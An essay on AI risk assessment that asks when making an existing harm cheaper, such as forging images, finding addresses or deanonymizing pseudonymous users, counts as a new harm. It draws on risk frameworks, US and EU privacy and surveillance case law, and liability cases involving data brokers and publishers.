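# When Making an Existing Harm Cheaper Counts as a New Harm in AI Risk Assessment

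## What does it mean to say that making a harm cheaper is a new harm?

AI risk assessors estimate how much harm an AI system could do, or help people do, so that companies and governments can decide whether and how to release it. Most of the harms they study are older than AI. People forged photographs, tracked down strangers and tried to grow dangerous microbes long before chatbots could help them. If a new AI model only makes such a harm quicker or easier to commit, it is unclear whether assessors should record a new harm, a larger amount of an old one, or nothing.

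A recurring argument in AI policy is that a model adds nothing if the harm was already possible. Careful writers attach conditions to this argument. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide for developers who let anyone download their models, says that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". Legislators have also put a version of the argument into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that term excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a large general-purpose AI model.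 The exclusion was one of several late changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, defines the term identically, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026).

Tse and colleagues ask whether the help is cheap elsewhere. Under the two statutes, the question is whether it is accessible elsewhere and in what form, so the answers can differ.

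Twenty years ago, someone skilled with photo-editing software could forge a nude image of a colleague in an evening. An app that does this in a minute lets a person with no skill and a passing grudge do it too, even though the forgery was already possible. Similarly, someone willing to spend a weekend searching could piece together a stranger's home address from sources such as a property register, an old club newsletter and the background of a holiday photo. When a model does this in seconds, the stranger loses what lawyers call practical obscurity, the protection a person has because public information about them is hard to find or assemble.

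The scientific literature on a known pathogen is already available, and a trained microbiologist can understand it. A novice cannot tell which papers matter or why a laboratory step has failed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, has a middle tier of biological risk for models that close this gap in knowledge. One of its examples is a model that provides accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in a manual. The novice would still need materials and a laboratory, and a chatbot is much less help in getting those.

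### The terms

The cost of a harm is everything an offender must spend or risk to do it: money, time, skill, effort and the chance of getting caught. Friction is the part of that cost that comes from inconvenience and difficulty, not from a legal ban. For example, a records office that opens only on weekday mornings creates friction for a stalker.

In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi argues that people do far more of something once it becomes easy, and far less of it once there is even a small barrier. He also argues that some systems depend on friction that nobody intended. When applying for jobs was tedious, an employer could advertise a post and read the applications that came in. He writes that AI-assisted applications have now flooded the public portals for software jobs, and that applicants who use those portals get nowhere. Each application is harmless by itself, so the harm he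 describes comes from their number.

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's ability to do something, compared with a stated alternative. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring harmful uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H. HAI is how well people do a task with the AI model, and H is how well they do it with only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model gives no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it.

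Reduced effort and uplift are two ways of describing the same change. Suppose a tool cuts a job from forty hours to two. Someone who was willing to spend forty hours could already succeed, so a test that records only success or failure will show no uplift for them. Someone who would never have spent more than an evening on it can succeed only with the tool. The job was "already possible" only for the first person, and for most unpleasant projects there are probably many more people like the second.

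Uplift concerns what a person can do, while risk concerns what is likely to happen, which also depends on how many people try and what stands in their way. Absolute risk is the total expected harm in a situation, from all sources. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a situation with a given AI model and a stated baseline situation. "Marginal" has its economic sense here, so a marginal risk can be enormous. Assessors often prefer marginal risk because it is easier to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) explains that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context to estimate absolute risk well, but a comparison can still be meaningful.

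The answer depends on the baseline, which may be the world before modern AI or the world with every rival model already in it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they mean.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Uplift ratios can mislead in the same way. A fivefold uplift adds four successes per thousand attempts for a group that starts with 1 success per thousand, but four hundred for a group that starts with 100.

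Counterfactual availability is whether an offender denied one source of help would get equal help from another. A library may hold the paper that a would-be poisoner needs, but if he would have lost interest before he got there, the library was not a substitute for the chatbot. People who make the "already possible" argument in its simplest form assume that if help exists somewhere, the offender would have found and used it.

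### Three claims in one phrase

People who call a harm "new" because it has become cheaper may mean that there will be more of it, that it has changed in kind, or that someone has done wrong by making it cheaper. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The simplest claim is that the quantity of harm increases. Forgers who used to make ten images a month now make a thousand, each as bad as the old ones. No single case has to be novel, because the claim depends only on the number of cases, counted or estimated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, takes roughly this approach in the lower of its two danger levels, called High. That level covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm".

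A difference in kind is a change in who can do a harm, to whom, or by what route. OpenAI's upper level, Critical, is for a "qualitatively new threat vector". A model at the lower level, High, needs safeguards (measures that make it harder to misuse or steal) before release, while a Critical model needs safeguards against misuse even during development. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

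People disagree about when more of an existing harm becomes a different harm. Suppose a model's help enables a novice to make a known pathogen for the first time. OpenAI classifies this as High, as growth in an existing danger, because the pathogen is not new. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as crossing a qualitative boundary. The novice's unaided score H is zero, so the ratio U becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. It is reasonable to consider either the threat, as OpenAI does, or the person's abilities, as Vaccaro and colleagues do. But the novice's case is a difference in kind, because that category includes changes in who can act.

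The flag needs some care, though, because an experiment can record zero successes even when some people outside the sample could succeed. If 2% of novices can manage a task unaided, a trial with twenty novices will record no successes about two times in three.

Blame is a different sort of claim, because it concerns what the person who made the harm easier to cause knew, intended and could have prevented. The two state laws come close to assigning blame. They define catastrophic risk as one where a developer's model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or to damage of at least about a billion dollars. Gluck notes that New York dropped stricter wording, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. But "materially contribute" helps define which risks a developer must plan for. California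 penalizes developers for failures such as not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident or not following their own safety framework. A developer would not break California's law just because its model contributed to a disaster.

One of the three claims can be true when another is false. A phone maker that improves its camera probably adds to the number of covert photographs, but hardly anyone would blame it or say that the offence had changed. Conversely, if the number of forged nude images stayed level while the victims changed from film stars to colleagues and former partners, the count would not show that the harm had reached people without a publicist or lawyer.

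Someone can also be to blame for an act that adds almost no harm. Suppose a clerk gives a woman's address to a man who has just said he means to hurt her. The clerk at the next window would have told him too, so the first clerk's marginal contribution is about zero, but few people would excuse him for that reason. The essay *Marginal Risk is BS* makes the same objection to AI developers. Its example is a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, which is not acceptable even if another laboratory is just as careless.

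The example is less clear-cut than the clerk's, because two such laboratories together run a risk of nearly 2% a month, so the second one's marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk. But the essay is right that "others are doing it anyway" is a point about consequences, not about blame.

### The case against counting every fall in cost

A serious objection is that if making a wrong easier were enough to condemn a tool, almost no useful tool would pass, because the same tool usually makes things easier for honest users too. Printing made libel easier, cameras made blackmail and voyeurism easier, and search engines made it easier to find someone who did not want to be found. Zvi, for all his interest in friction, starts from the principle that "By default more friction is bad and less friction is good." The openness that lets an attacker strip the safeguards from a downloadable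 model also lets defenders run it on their own machines to look for security holes, as Tse and colleagues point out. It also lets researchers adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect.

A definition of new harm can easily become too broad. OpenAI requires that a risk be "net new" before the company tracks it closely. An outcome meets that test if nobody could bring it about with existing tools, such as those of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Taken alone, the phrase "for that cost" would make an outcome count as new if it became even a tenth cheaper. OpenAI avoids this by adding four more criteria, including severity, which requires that the harm kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That keeps the list of tracked risks short, but it also excludes the forged image and the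 stranger's address, since no single case comes near the threshold. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other policies. Still, anyone who relies on severity alone to limit what counts as a new harm will miss harms that are individually small and very numerous.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out, advises policymakers to ask whether AI models present risks beyond those that society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. This is a fair test of any alleged new harm, and it excludes ordinary tools that add no such risk. But a tool can still add a risk by making a familiar task easier. People became used to open property registers when searching one took a weekend, so they had accepted the register along with the effort of using it.

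A finding of new harm also does not have to lead to a ban on the tool. Many legislatures made it a crime to film people secretly in changing rooms without banning cameras.

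## When does the law treat easier access to public information as an injury?

In several important cases, courts in the United States and the European Union have decided that people lose something when information that was already public becomes much easier to find. But each ruling belongs to a particular body of law, and no court has drawn from them a general rule that easier access is an injury.

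### Charles Medico's criminal record

The U.S. Supreme Court introduced the phrase "practical obscurity" into American law in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The case was about "rap sheets", the records of arrests, charges, convictions and sentences that the FBI then held on more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records.

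The journalists were curious because a state crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the files on three of the Medicos after they died. It would not release any file on the fourth, Charles Medico, so the journalists sued for whatever in it was already a matter of public record. The Department of Justice replied that it had no record of financial crimes by him and refused to confirm or deny anything else.

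Arrests, indictments, convictions and sentences are public events, and court records usually document them. If Medico had a criminal record, the items in it were probably on paper in some courthouse, but collecting them all was harder. Only three states (Florida, Wisconsin and Oklahoma) let the public obtain a summary of a person's criminal history, and even those summaries might omit events in other states. The other 47 restricted access to the summaries but left records of the individual events open.

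The appeals court had held that Medico's privacy interest in public-record facts was minimal at best, and the journalists argued that it was close to zero. This is the legal version of the "already possible" argument. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected it as a "cramped notion of personal privacy".

He argued that privacy is not the same as secrecy. Almost every fact about a person is known to someone else, so privacy has to include some control over how far a fact spreads. He also pointed to the federal money spent on compiling and indexing the files, and reasoned that the journalists would have had no reason to file a request if the items had been freely available. He wrote that there was "a vast difference" between the records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country might turn up and a computerized summary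 in one place.

Stevens also considered the passage of time. In an earlier case, the Air Force Academy had posted summaries of disciplinary hearings on 40 bulletin boards. The Court still accepted that identifying a former cadet years later could harm him, because people who had read about him might have forgotten. The FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, so its computers stored information that people would otherwise have forgotten.

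If people pay for a compilation, or for a tool that makes one, AI assessors can infer that the scattered originals were not a full substitute for it. The payment shows that somebody values the compilation, but not that it does any harm.

The Court then weighed this privacy interest against the public's interest in disclosure. Stevens held that the statute exists to show people what their government is doing. Any arrests of Medico would reveal nothing about how the congressman behaved or how the Defense Department awarded contracts. The Court therefore ruled that the FBI could refuse all requests of this kind about private citizens, without weighing each one. All nine justices agreed that Medico's file should stay closed, but Harry Blackmun and William Brennan objected to the blanket rule because it would also cover a candidate for Congress with a recent conviction for tax fraud.

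The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Stevens noted in a footnote that privacy under this statute is a different question from privacy under the Constitution or in a lawsuit for damages. He cited *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), in which the Court held that a state may not punish a broadcaster for naming a dead rape victim when the name came from public records. A reporter who assembled Medico's history from courthouse records could probably have published it. So the Court allowed the government to refuse to make the information easier to find, but it did not stop anyone else from gathering it or making it easier for others to find.

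The balancing was also easy, since the Court gave the public interest almost no weight. We can therefore infer little from the case about how a court would weigh practical obscurity against a strong reason for disclosure.

### A search engine's share of the harm

In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to a private company. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* had printed two short notices naming Mario Costeja González as the owner of a property being auctioned to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, people who searched Google for his name still found the notices. He complained to Spain's data protection agency, which took no action against the newspaper, since it had printed the notices lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links.

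The court upheld the principle behind that order. It reasoned that a search engine's use of personal information is separate from the publisher's and additional to it. Few people have a reason to look at an old newspaper page, but a search for a person's name gathers whatever the web holds about them into an organized list, from which anyone can build a profile. Without the search engine, people could have connected those items only with great difficulty, if at all. The court concluded that the link could intrude on privacy more seriously than the page itself. Google could therefore have to remove the link from results for a person's name even if the page was lawful and stayed online.

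This is closer to the problem of AI risk than Medico's case. The party that made the information easier to get was neither its source nor its keeper. The court judged that party's separate contribution, or marginal effect in the terms of AI risk assessment, instead of asking whether the information was already available.

The court could do this because European data protection law gives people rights against organizations that process information about them, whether or not they can prove any damage. The court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, had recommended the opposite because he thought a search engine is not generally responsible for the personal data on the pages it indexes. The right is also limited, and someone who plays a role in public life may have to accept the link. An American legislature that copied the rule would face a free speech challenge, because *Cox* and later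 cases strongly protect people who repeat lawfully obtained public facts.

### What it costs to follow someone

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that lawmakers should care in general when an activity becomes easier. He starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a person's right by the duty it places on other people. A landowner has a right against trespassers because they have a duty to keep out. But a tall fence also keeps them out, without a court's help, by making entry difficult.

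Surden calls physical and technological barriers "structural constraints". Some, like the fence, are deliberate. Others, which he calls latent, are by-products of the current state of technology. Legislatures don't need to forbid people from seeing inside a closed bag from across the street, because nobody can do it. A cheap scanner that made it possible would remove that protection without any change in the law.

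Surden asks lawmakers to consider, ideally before a new tool spreads, whether people had been relying on the barrier it removes and whether what the barrier prevented was actually bad. He does not conclude that the law should restore every such barrier. These barriers are crude. The effort of searching paper archives stops a stalker, but it also stops someone tracing a lost cousin. A law can forbid the stalking and still allow the search for the cousin. This partly answers the objection that almost every useful tool makes some wrong easier.

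American courts have dealt with this idea most often in cases about police tracking. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that officers carry out a search when they intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". They usually need a warrant from a judge to do so. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that officers who followed a car on public roads with the help of a radio beeper had not carried out a search, since the car was in plain view throughout. Anyone who took the trouble could have found out about the journey, just as they could have found out about Medico's convictions.

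Twenty-nine years later, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Five justices thought that tracking a car for that long intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so people could count on the police not to do it in an ordinary investigation.

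Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it costs federal agents to track one person by different methods. The estimates include agents' time at $50 an hour, fuel, and service fees, but not the price of equipment or the time agents spend studying the results.

| Method | Per hour, over 1 day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
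|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over 28 days, five-car pursuit costs about 770 times as much as GPS. The saving comes almost entirely from labour, since tracking with a beeper still takes two agents on the road at all hours, while tracking with GPS takes them only to install and remove the device. At the time of *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Covertly following 3,000 people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, and the FBI had 13,785.

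Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these figures that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Their rule fits the decided cases. The Court did not call the use of a beeper a search when it cut the cost of covert pursuit by a factor of about 2.6. For four weeks of tracking, GPS cost less than the beeper by a factor of nearly 300, and five justices called its use a search.

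That fit is weak support for the number ten, because on the four-week figures any cut-off from three to 290 would have separated the beeper from the GPS device. The paper calls the line "somewhat arbitrary" and presents cost as one factor among several. Its price list is more useful, because it shows that people can estimate a fall in cost from public sources and argue about the assumptions.

### Seven days, then two hours

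In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a Supreme Court majority adopted Alito's reasoning about cost, though Alito himself dissented. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, but left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

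The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with two hours of phone location data. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and the police could not identify him. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce the locations of all phones within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. Google found 19 users and withheld their names. Officers then asked for two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, for nine of the 19, and finally for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

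On June 29, 2026, the Court decided by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search. Four justices joined Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote, reasoning that the location records were Chatrie's property. The ruling may not help Chatrie himself. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and lower courts had already allowed the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

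Kagan repeated the passage from *Jones* in which Alito called long surveillance "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". She wrote that phone records let police reconstruct anyone's movements "easily and cheaply", and that Google's records let them do it "with no real effort". She also recounted that Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. Some of that growth must have come from police forces learning that the method existed, but few would have used it so often if each request had required a surveillance team.

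However, cost per hour cannot explain the decision by itself. Gorsuch asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. At Bankston and Soltani's rates, two hours of five-car pursuit costs $550, which most police forces would spend to catch an armed robber. If police could always afford two hours of tracking, technology did not remove much of a barrier to it.

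Kagan's answer was that the officers did not know whom to follow until the robbery was over, so getting the same record by older means would have required following everyone in the area beforehand. Officers now had easy access to a standing record of hundreds of millions of people, from which they could pick the two hours they wanted. In her view, being able to pick out a short period was convenient for the police and did little to limit their power. Twelve years earlier, Bankston and Soltani had made the related point that the cost of tracking each person approaches zero as the number of people under surveillance grows.

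She had other reasons for refusing to exempt short periods. A single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. Even a brief look inside a house is a search, including when officers open the front door and see only a rug. A time limit would also be hard to apply, since an officer with a six-hour allowance might ask for the morning's records and then, after a half-hour gap, the afternoon's.

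These reasons depend on what location data can reveal, which the Court gave a lot of weight. Kagan stressed that a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and that many people use Google's records as a kind of diary. But neither sensitivity nor ease of access is enough on its own for Fourth Amendment protection, as bank records show. Under a 1976 decision that still stands, customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records of them. Police can obtain those records without much effort, and Alito pointed out in his dissent that they can also show which clinics people visit and which churches and parties they give money to. The Court distinguished location data on the grounds that it is far more revealing and that phone users don't share it in any real sense, since it accumulates as they go about their lives.

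Cost and sensitivity probably mattered for different reasons. Officers who enter a house or tap a phone are carrying out a search whatever it costs them. Cost matters for things that outsiders could always have observed with enough effort, such as a person's movements around town. For these, the past expense of surveillance explains why people could reasonably expect privacy at all, and sensitivity helps explain why the Court protected this kind of record and not others. *Chatrie* does not separate the two cleanly, because Google's data covered private places as well as public streets.

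Alito, who wrote the cost passage in *Jones*, thought the majority had gone too far. On his reading, all that matters now is whether police can easily get location information with technology that an earlier age lacked. He had always thought people should expect brief tracking, and he considered two hours plainly brief. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but dissented because she thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google. Alito overstates his complaint, since the majority left the bank records decision in place, but he is right that the Court gave little guidance for other kinds of data, such as search histories or online purchases. The Court also did not say how large a fall in cost would be enough, and it has not adopted the tenfold rule or any other.

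The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a jealous former partner who obtains the same location data does not violate it. Geofence searches of Google's records had already become difficult again before the ruling. In July 2025 Google began storing this location history on users' devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

### Losses too small to notice

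A test based on people's expectations protects them less as they get used to intrusions. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue that American privacy law makes this worse. They distinguish "chops", which are large and obvious intrusions, from "nicks", which are small ones such as a doorbell camera or a phone that unlocks by scanning its owner's face. The law ignores nicks because they carry little immediate risk and usually don't make surveillance as much easier as chops do. People then get used to them, and because judges look to people's expectations when deciding what counts as a violation, the next intrusion is held to a lower standard. *Privacy Nicks* warns that the law eventually permits whatever people will tolerate.

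*Chatrie* is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. More than nine in ten Americans own a smartphone, and many apps track its location, yet the Court still found a reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of location records. But one ruling about the police does not show that expectations of privacy persist elsewhere, such as in shops or workplaces.

The theory also exposes a gap in the tenfold rule. Bankston and Soltani avoid the problem of shifting expectations by relying on prices, but they compare each technique with the previous one. Suppose three successive tools each cut the cost of finding someone to a quarter of what it was. The cost has fallen by a factor of 64, but no single tool cut it tenfold. An assessor can catch this only by also comparing the latest tool's cost with the cost at a fixed date in the past.

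Counting every nick as an injury would bring back the problem of condemning nearly every useful tool. Hartzog and colleagues mostly avoid this by moving away from individual injury. They want lawmakers to consider effects on groups, regulate how products are designed, and ban some tools and practices outright. Whether a ban is justified then depends on how dangerous the tool is, and people can debate that without deciding whether one more doorbell camera has injured anyone.

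The idea of protecting obscurity directly is older. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, argued that internet users may depend on obscurity more than on anything else to protect their privacy, and that courts had largely ignored it because nobody had defined it well. Proposals in 2026 have been more concrete. *Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler, 2026) deals with people hiding from abusers. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, let an abuser find a victim's address with a few clicks and a few dollars. The article's remedy is a central system through which a victim could make one request and oblige every broker to keep the information hidden. (Whether a broker should also answer for a customer's crime is a separate question.)

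Other legal scholars have called for a wider right to obscurity, made up of several specific rules instead of one constitutional guarantee. Governments would have to avoid eroding people's obscurity, stop companies from eroding it unreasonably, and give people ways to maintain it. The rules could range from duties on data brokers to a complete ban on facial recognition.

Free speech is the main legal obstacle to these proposals in the United States. Brokers can argue that much of what they sell comes from public records and that *Cox* protects their right to repeat it. Sharma and her co-authors reply that a rule limited to victims of abuse is narrow, and that the government has a compelling interest in preventing violence. That reply is strongest for someone with a stalker and much weaker for someone who just doesn't want strangers to be able to look up their address, though both have lost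 the same protection.

### Language models and pseudonymous accounts

Many people write online under a pseudonym and depend on nobody having the patience to identify them. They mention a city in one post, an employer's industry in another and a university course in a third. Each detail is public, and together they may fit only one person. Their position is much like Medico's, except that nobody has yet compiled their details into a file.

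Language models can now compile public information about a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested an AI agent with web access on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They removed the direct identifiers and asked the agent to identify each person. It correctly identified about two-thirds of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. The process cost roughly $1 to $4 per person.

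The team also tried to match accounts between two collections of profiles. When nine in ten matches had to be correct, methods using language models found up to 68% of the true pairs, while the best older method found almost none. This is a larger change than a lower price for an existing service, because automated matching of ordinary prose had barely worked before.

In another 2026 study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li used a widely available model and web search to analyze interviews that Anthropic had released after removing identifying details. Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, and in some cases to a single person.

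Lermen and colleagues estimate that a dedicated human investigator would need hours to do what their agent did. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani allow for an agent's time, even one hour costs more than twelve times as much as the most expensive of these identifications, so the drop in cost passes their tenfold test. The comparison is rough because it relies on an estimate of human effort. The success rate may also overstate how well the method would work on people who are hiding, such as whistleblowers or abuse victims, because people who once linked an account to their real name have probably been less careful in their posts. But someone who wants to unmask one particular critic can spend far more than $4.

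The rulings on Medico, Costeja and Chatrie give such a critic limited help. An individual who unmasks someone with a chatbot is neither a government agency answering a records request nor a police officer. European data protection law exempts purely personal activities, though it could apply if the individual published the name. If the police used the same method, a defendant could cite *Chatrie* and argue that officers once would not have had time to read ten years of his posts. Prosecutors would reply that he had put them online for anyone to read.

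## When does the law blame someone for making another's wrongdoing easier?

When a court treats the loss of practical obscurity as an injury, it recognizes that a person who has become easier to find has lost something. Separate legal tests determine whether anyone who helped a stalker is also liable if the stalker attacks that person. In one American case, the court found that discovering a woman's work address did not injure her privacy, but held that the company that sold the address owed her a duty of care.

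### Amy Boyer's work address

In the summer of 1999, Liam Youens began buying information about a woman named Amy Boyer from Docusearch, an online investigation service. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (2003), he paid $20 for a search for her date of birth and $45 for one that turned up her social security number. Her home address cost him another $30, and the address of her workplace cost $109. A subcontractor got the work address by phoning Boyer and lying about the reason for the call. Five weeks after receiving that address, Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself.

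Boyer's estate sued Docusearch in federal court, and the federal judge asked the state's highest court to settle several points of New Hampshire law. On privacy, the state court held that a work address is not private if the public can readily see where the person works, so the estate could not sue over its discovery as an intrusion. (The lie on the telephone was another matter, because state consumer law forbids it.)

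The court started from a rule that favoured Docusearch, that private citizens generally have no duty to protect others from criminals, since they may normally assume that people will obey the law. But there is an exception for someone whose own conduct creates "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". The exception would apply if a crime was foreseeable. On that question, the court relied on general facts: stalkers sometimes use investigators to find their victims, about 1.4 million Americans were stalking victims each year, and stalking can lead to murder. It also considered identity theft, which a social security number makes easier. It concluded that an investigator must take reasonable care before disclosing a third person's details to a client.

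None of this depended on what Docusearch knew about Youens. The court thought the duty applied especially when a seller does not know the client or the client's purpose. There was also some evidence that the company had foreseen this danger. The privacy group EPIC, citing the estate's filing, reported in a brief that Docusearch's owners had named "jealous ex-boyfriends" among the customers they wanted to avoid.

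*Brokered Abuse* (2024), a book chapter on data brokers, points out that legal tests based on knowledge or intent can reward a broker for asking no questions. For example, a California law against posting a registered stalking victim's home address applies only to someone who intends to threaten the victim or to incite imminent violence, so a broker who sells to anyone without asking questions can easily avoid it. New Hampshire's test removes that reward because it covers what a seller should have realized. To show how far prices have fallen, the chapter describes a stalker who bought a judge's home address for less than $2 in 2013 and later fired at the house, narrowly missing the judge.

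The New Hampshire ruling did not find Docusearch liable. To win, the estate would still have had to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the death. Causation was open to argument because Youens had given Docusearch a home address for Boyer, so he could perhaps have followed her to work without paying $109.

### A manual for murder

Foreseeability may not be enough for liability when the help consists of published words. In 1993 Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill his ex-wife and their eight-year-old son. Perry killed them both and a third person, after preparing with the help of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting murder.

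For the purposes of its motion to end the case early, Paladin conceded that it had meant the book to train professional murderers, and argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The trial judge agreed, but a federal appeals court reversed him in 1997, in an opinion by Judge Michael Luttig (largely reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so the ruling stood and the relatives could take their claim to a jury.

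Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might sometimes bar a claim based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that a reader could misuse information, because the fear of lawsuits might discourage people from publishing useful material. But he saw no reason to protect a publisher whose purpose was to help criminals. He used the same distinction to reassure film-makers and broadcasters who worried about being sued over copycat crimes. Someone who imitates a murder in a film is misusing the film, whereas Perry used *Hit Man* as its publisher intended.

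This makes *Rice* less of a threat to AI developers than it may seem. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to concede that it meant to train murderers, and the product has many other uses. However, Luttig also stressed that the instructions were so detailed that it was as if the instructor had been with the killer throughout. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions fits that description better than any book, although how closely it guides a user is not evidence of what the developer wanted.

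### Tools with lawful uses

Copyright law has the clearest rules for companies whose products some customers misuse. The leading case, *Sony v. Universal* (1984), concerned the Betamax, a home video recorder. A lower court had found that illegal copying was its main or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people could lawfully tape a programme to watch later. It held that selling equipment "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" did not make Sony responsible for customers who infringed copyright with it.

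*Grokster* (2005) added an exception for sellers who encourage the lawbreaking. The Court held that a jury could find two makers of file-sharing software liable, even though the software had lawful uses, because they had promoted it as a tool for copying music and films illegally. The companies had also chosen not to filter out pirated files, but the Court treated this only as further evidence of their purpose, because a failure to prevent infringement would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

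Sony later took the other side, when its music business and other record companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider. Over about two years, Cox had received 163,148 notices that particular connections had carried pirated music. The record companies pointed out that in that time Cox permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

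In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing they will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seems to have rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which a company could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

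Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought this rule too narrow. She imagined a customer who tells a shop assistant that he needs a new internet connection because his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sell him one without risking liability. The customer is much like the man who asks a clerk for a woman's address and says he means to hurt her. Sotomayor would sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will use it to shoot someone. In her view, Cox was not liable because the notices identified a connection, which a whole household or university residence might share, rather than the person using it.

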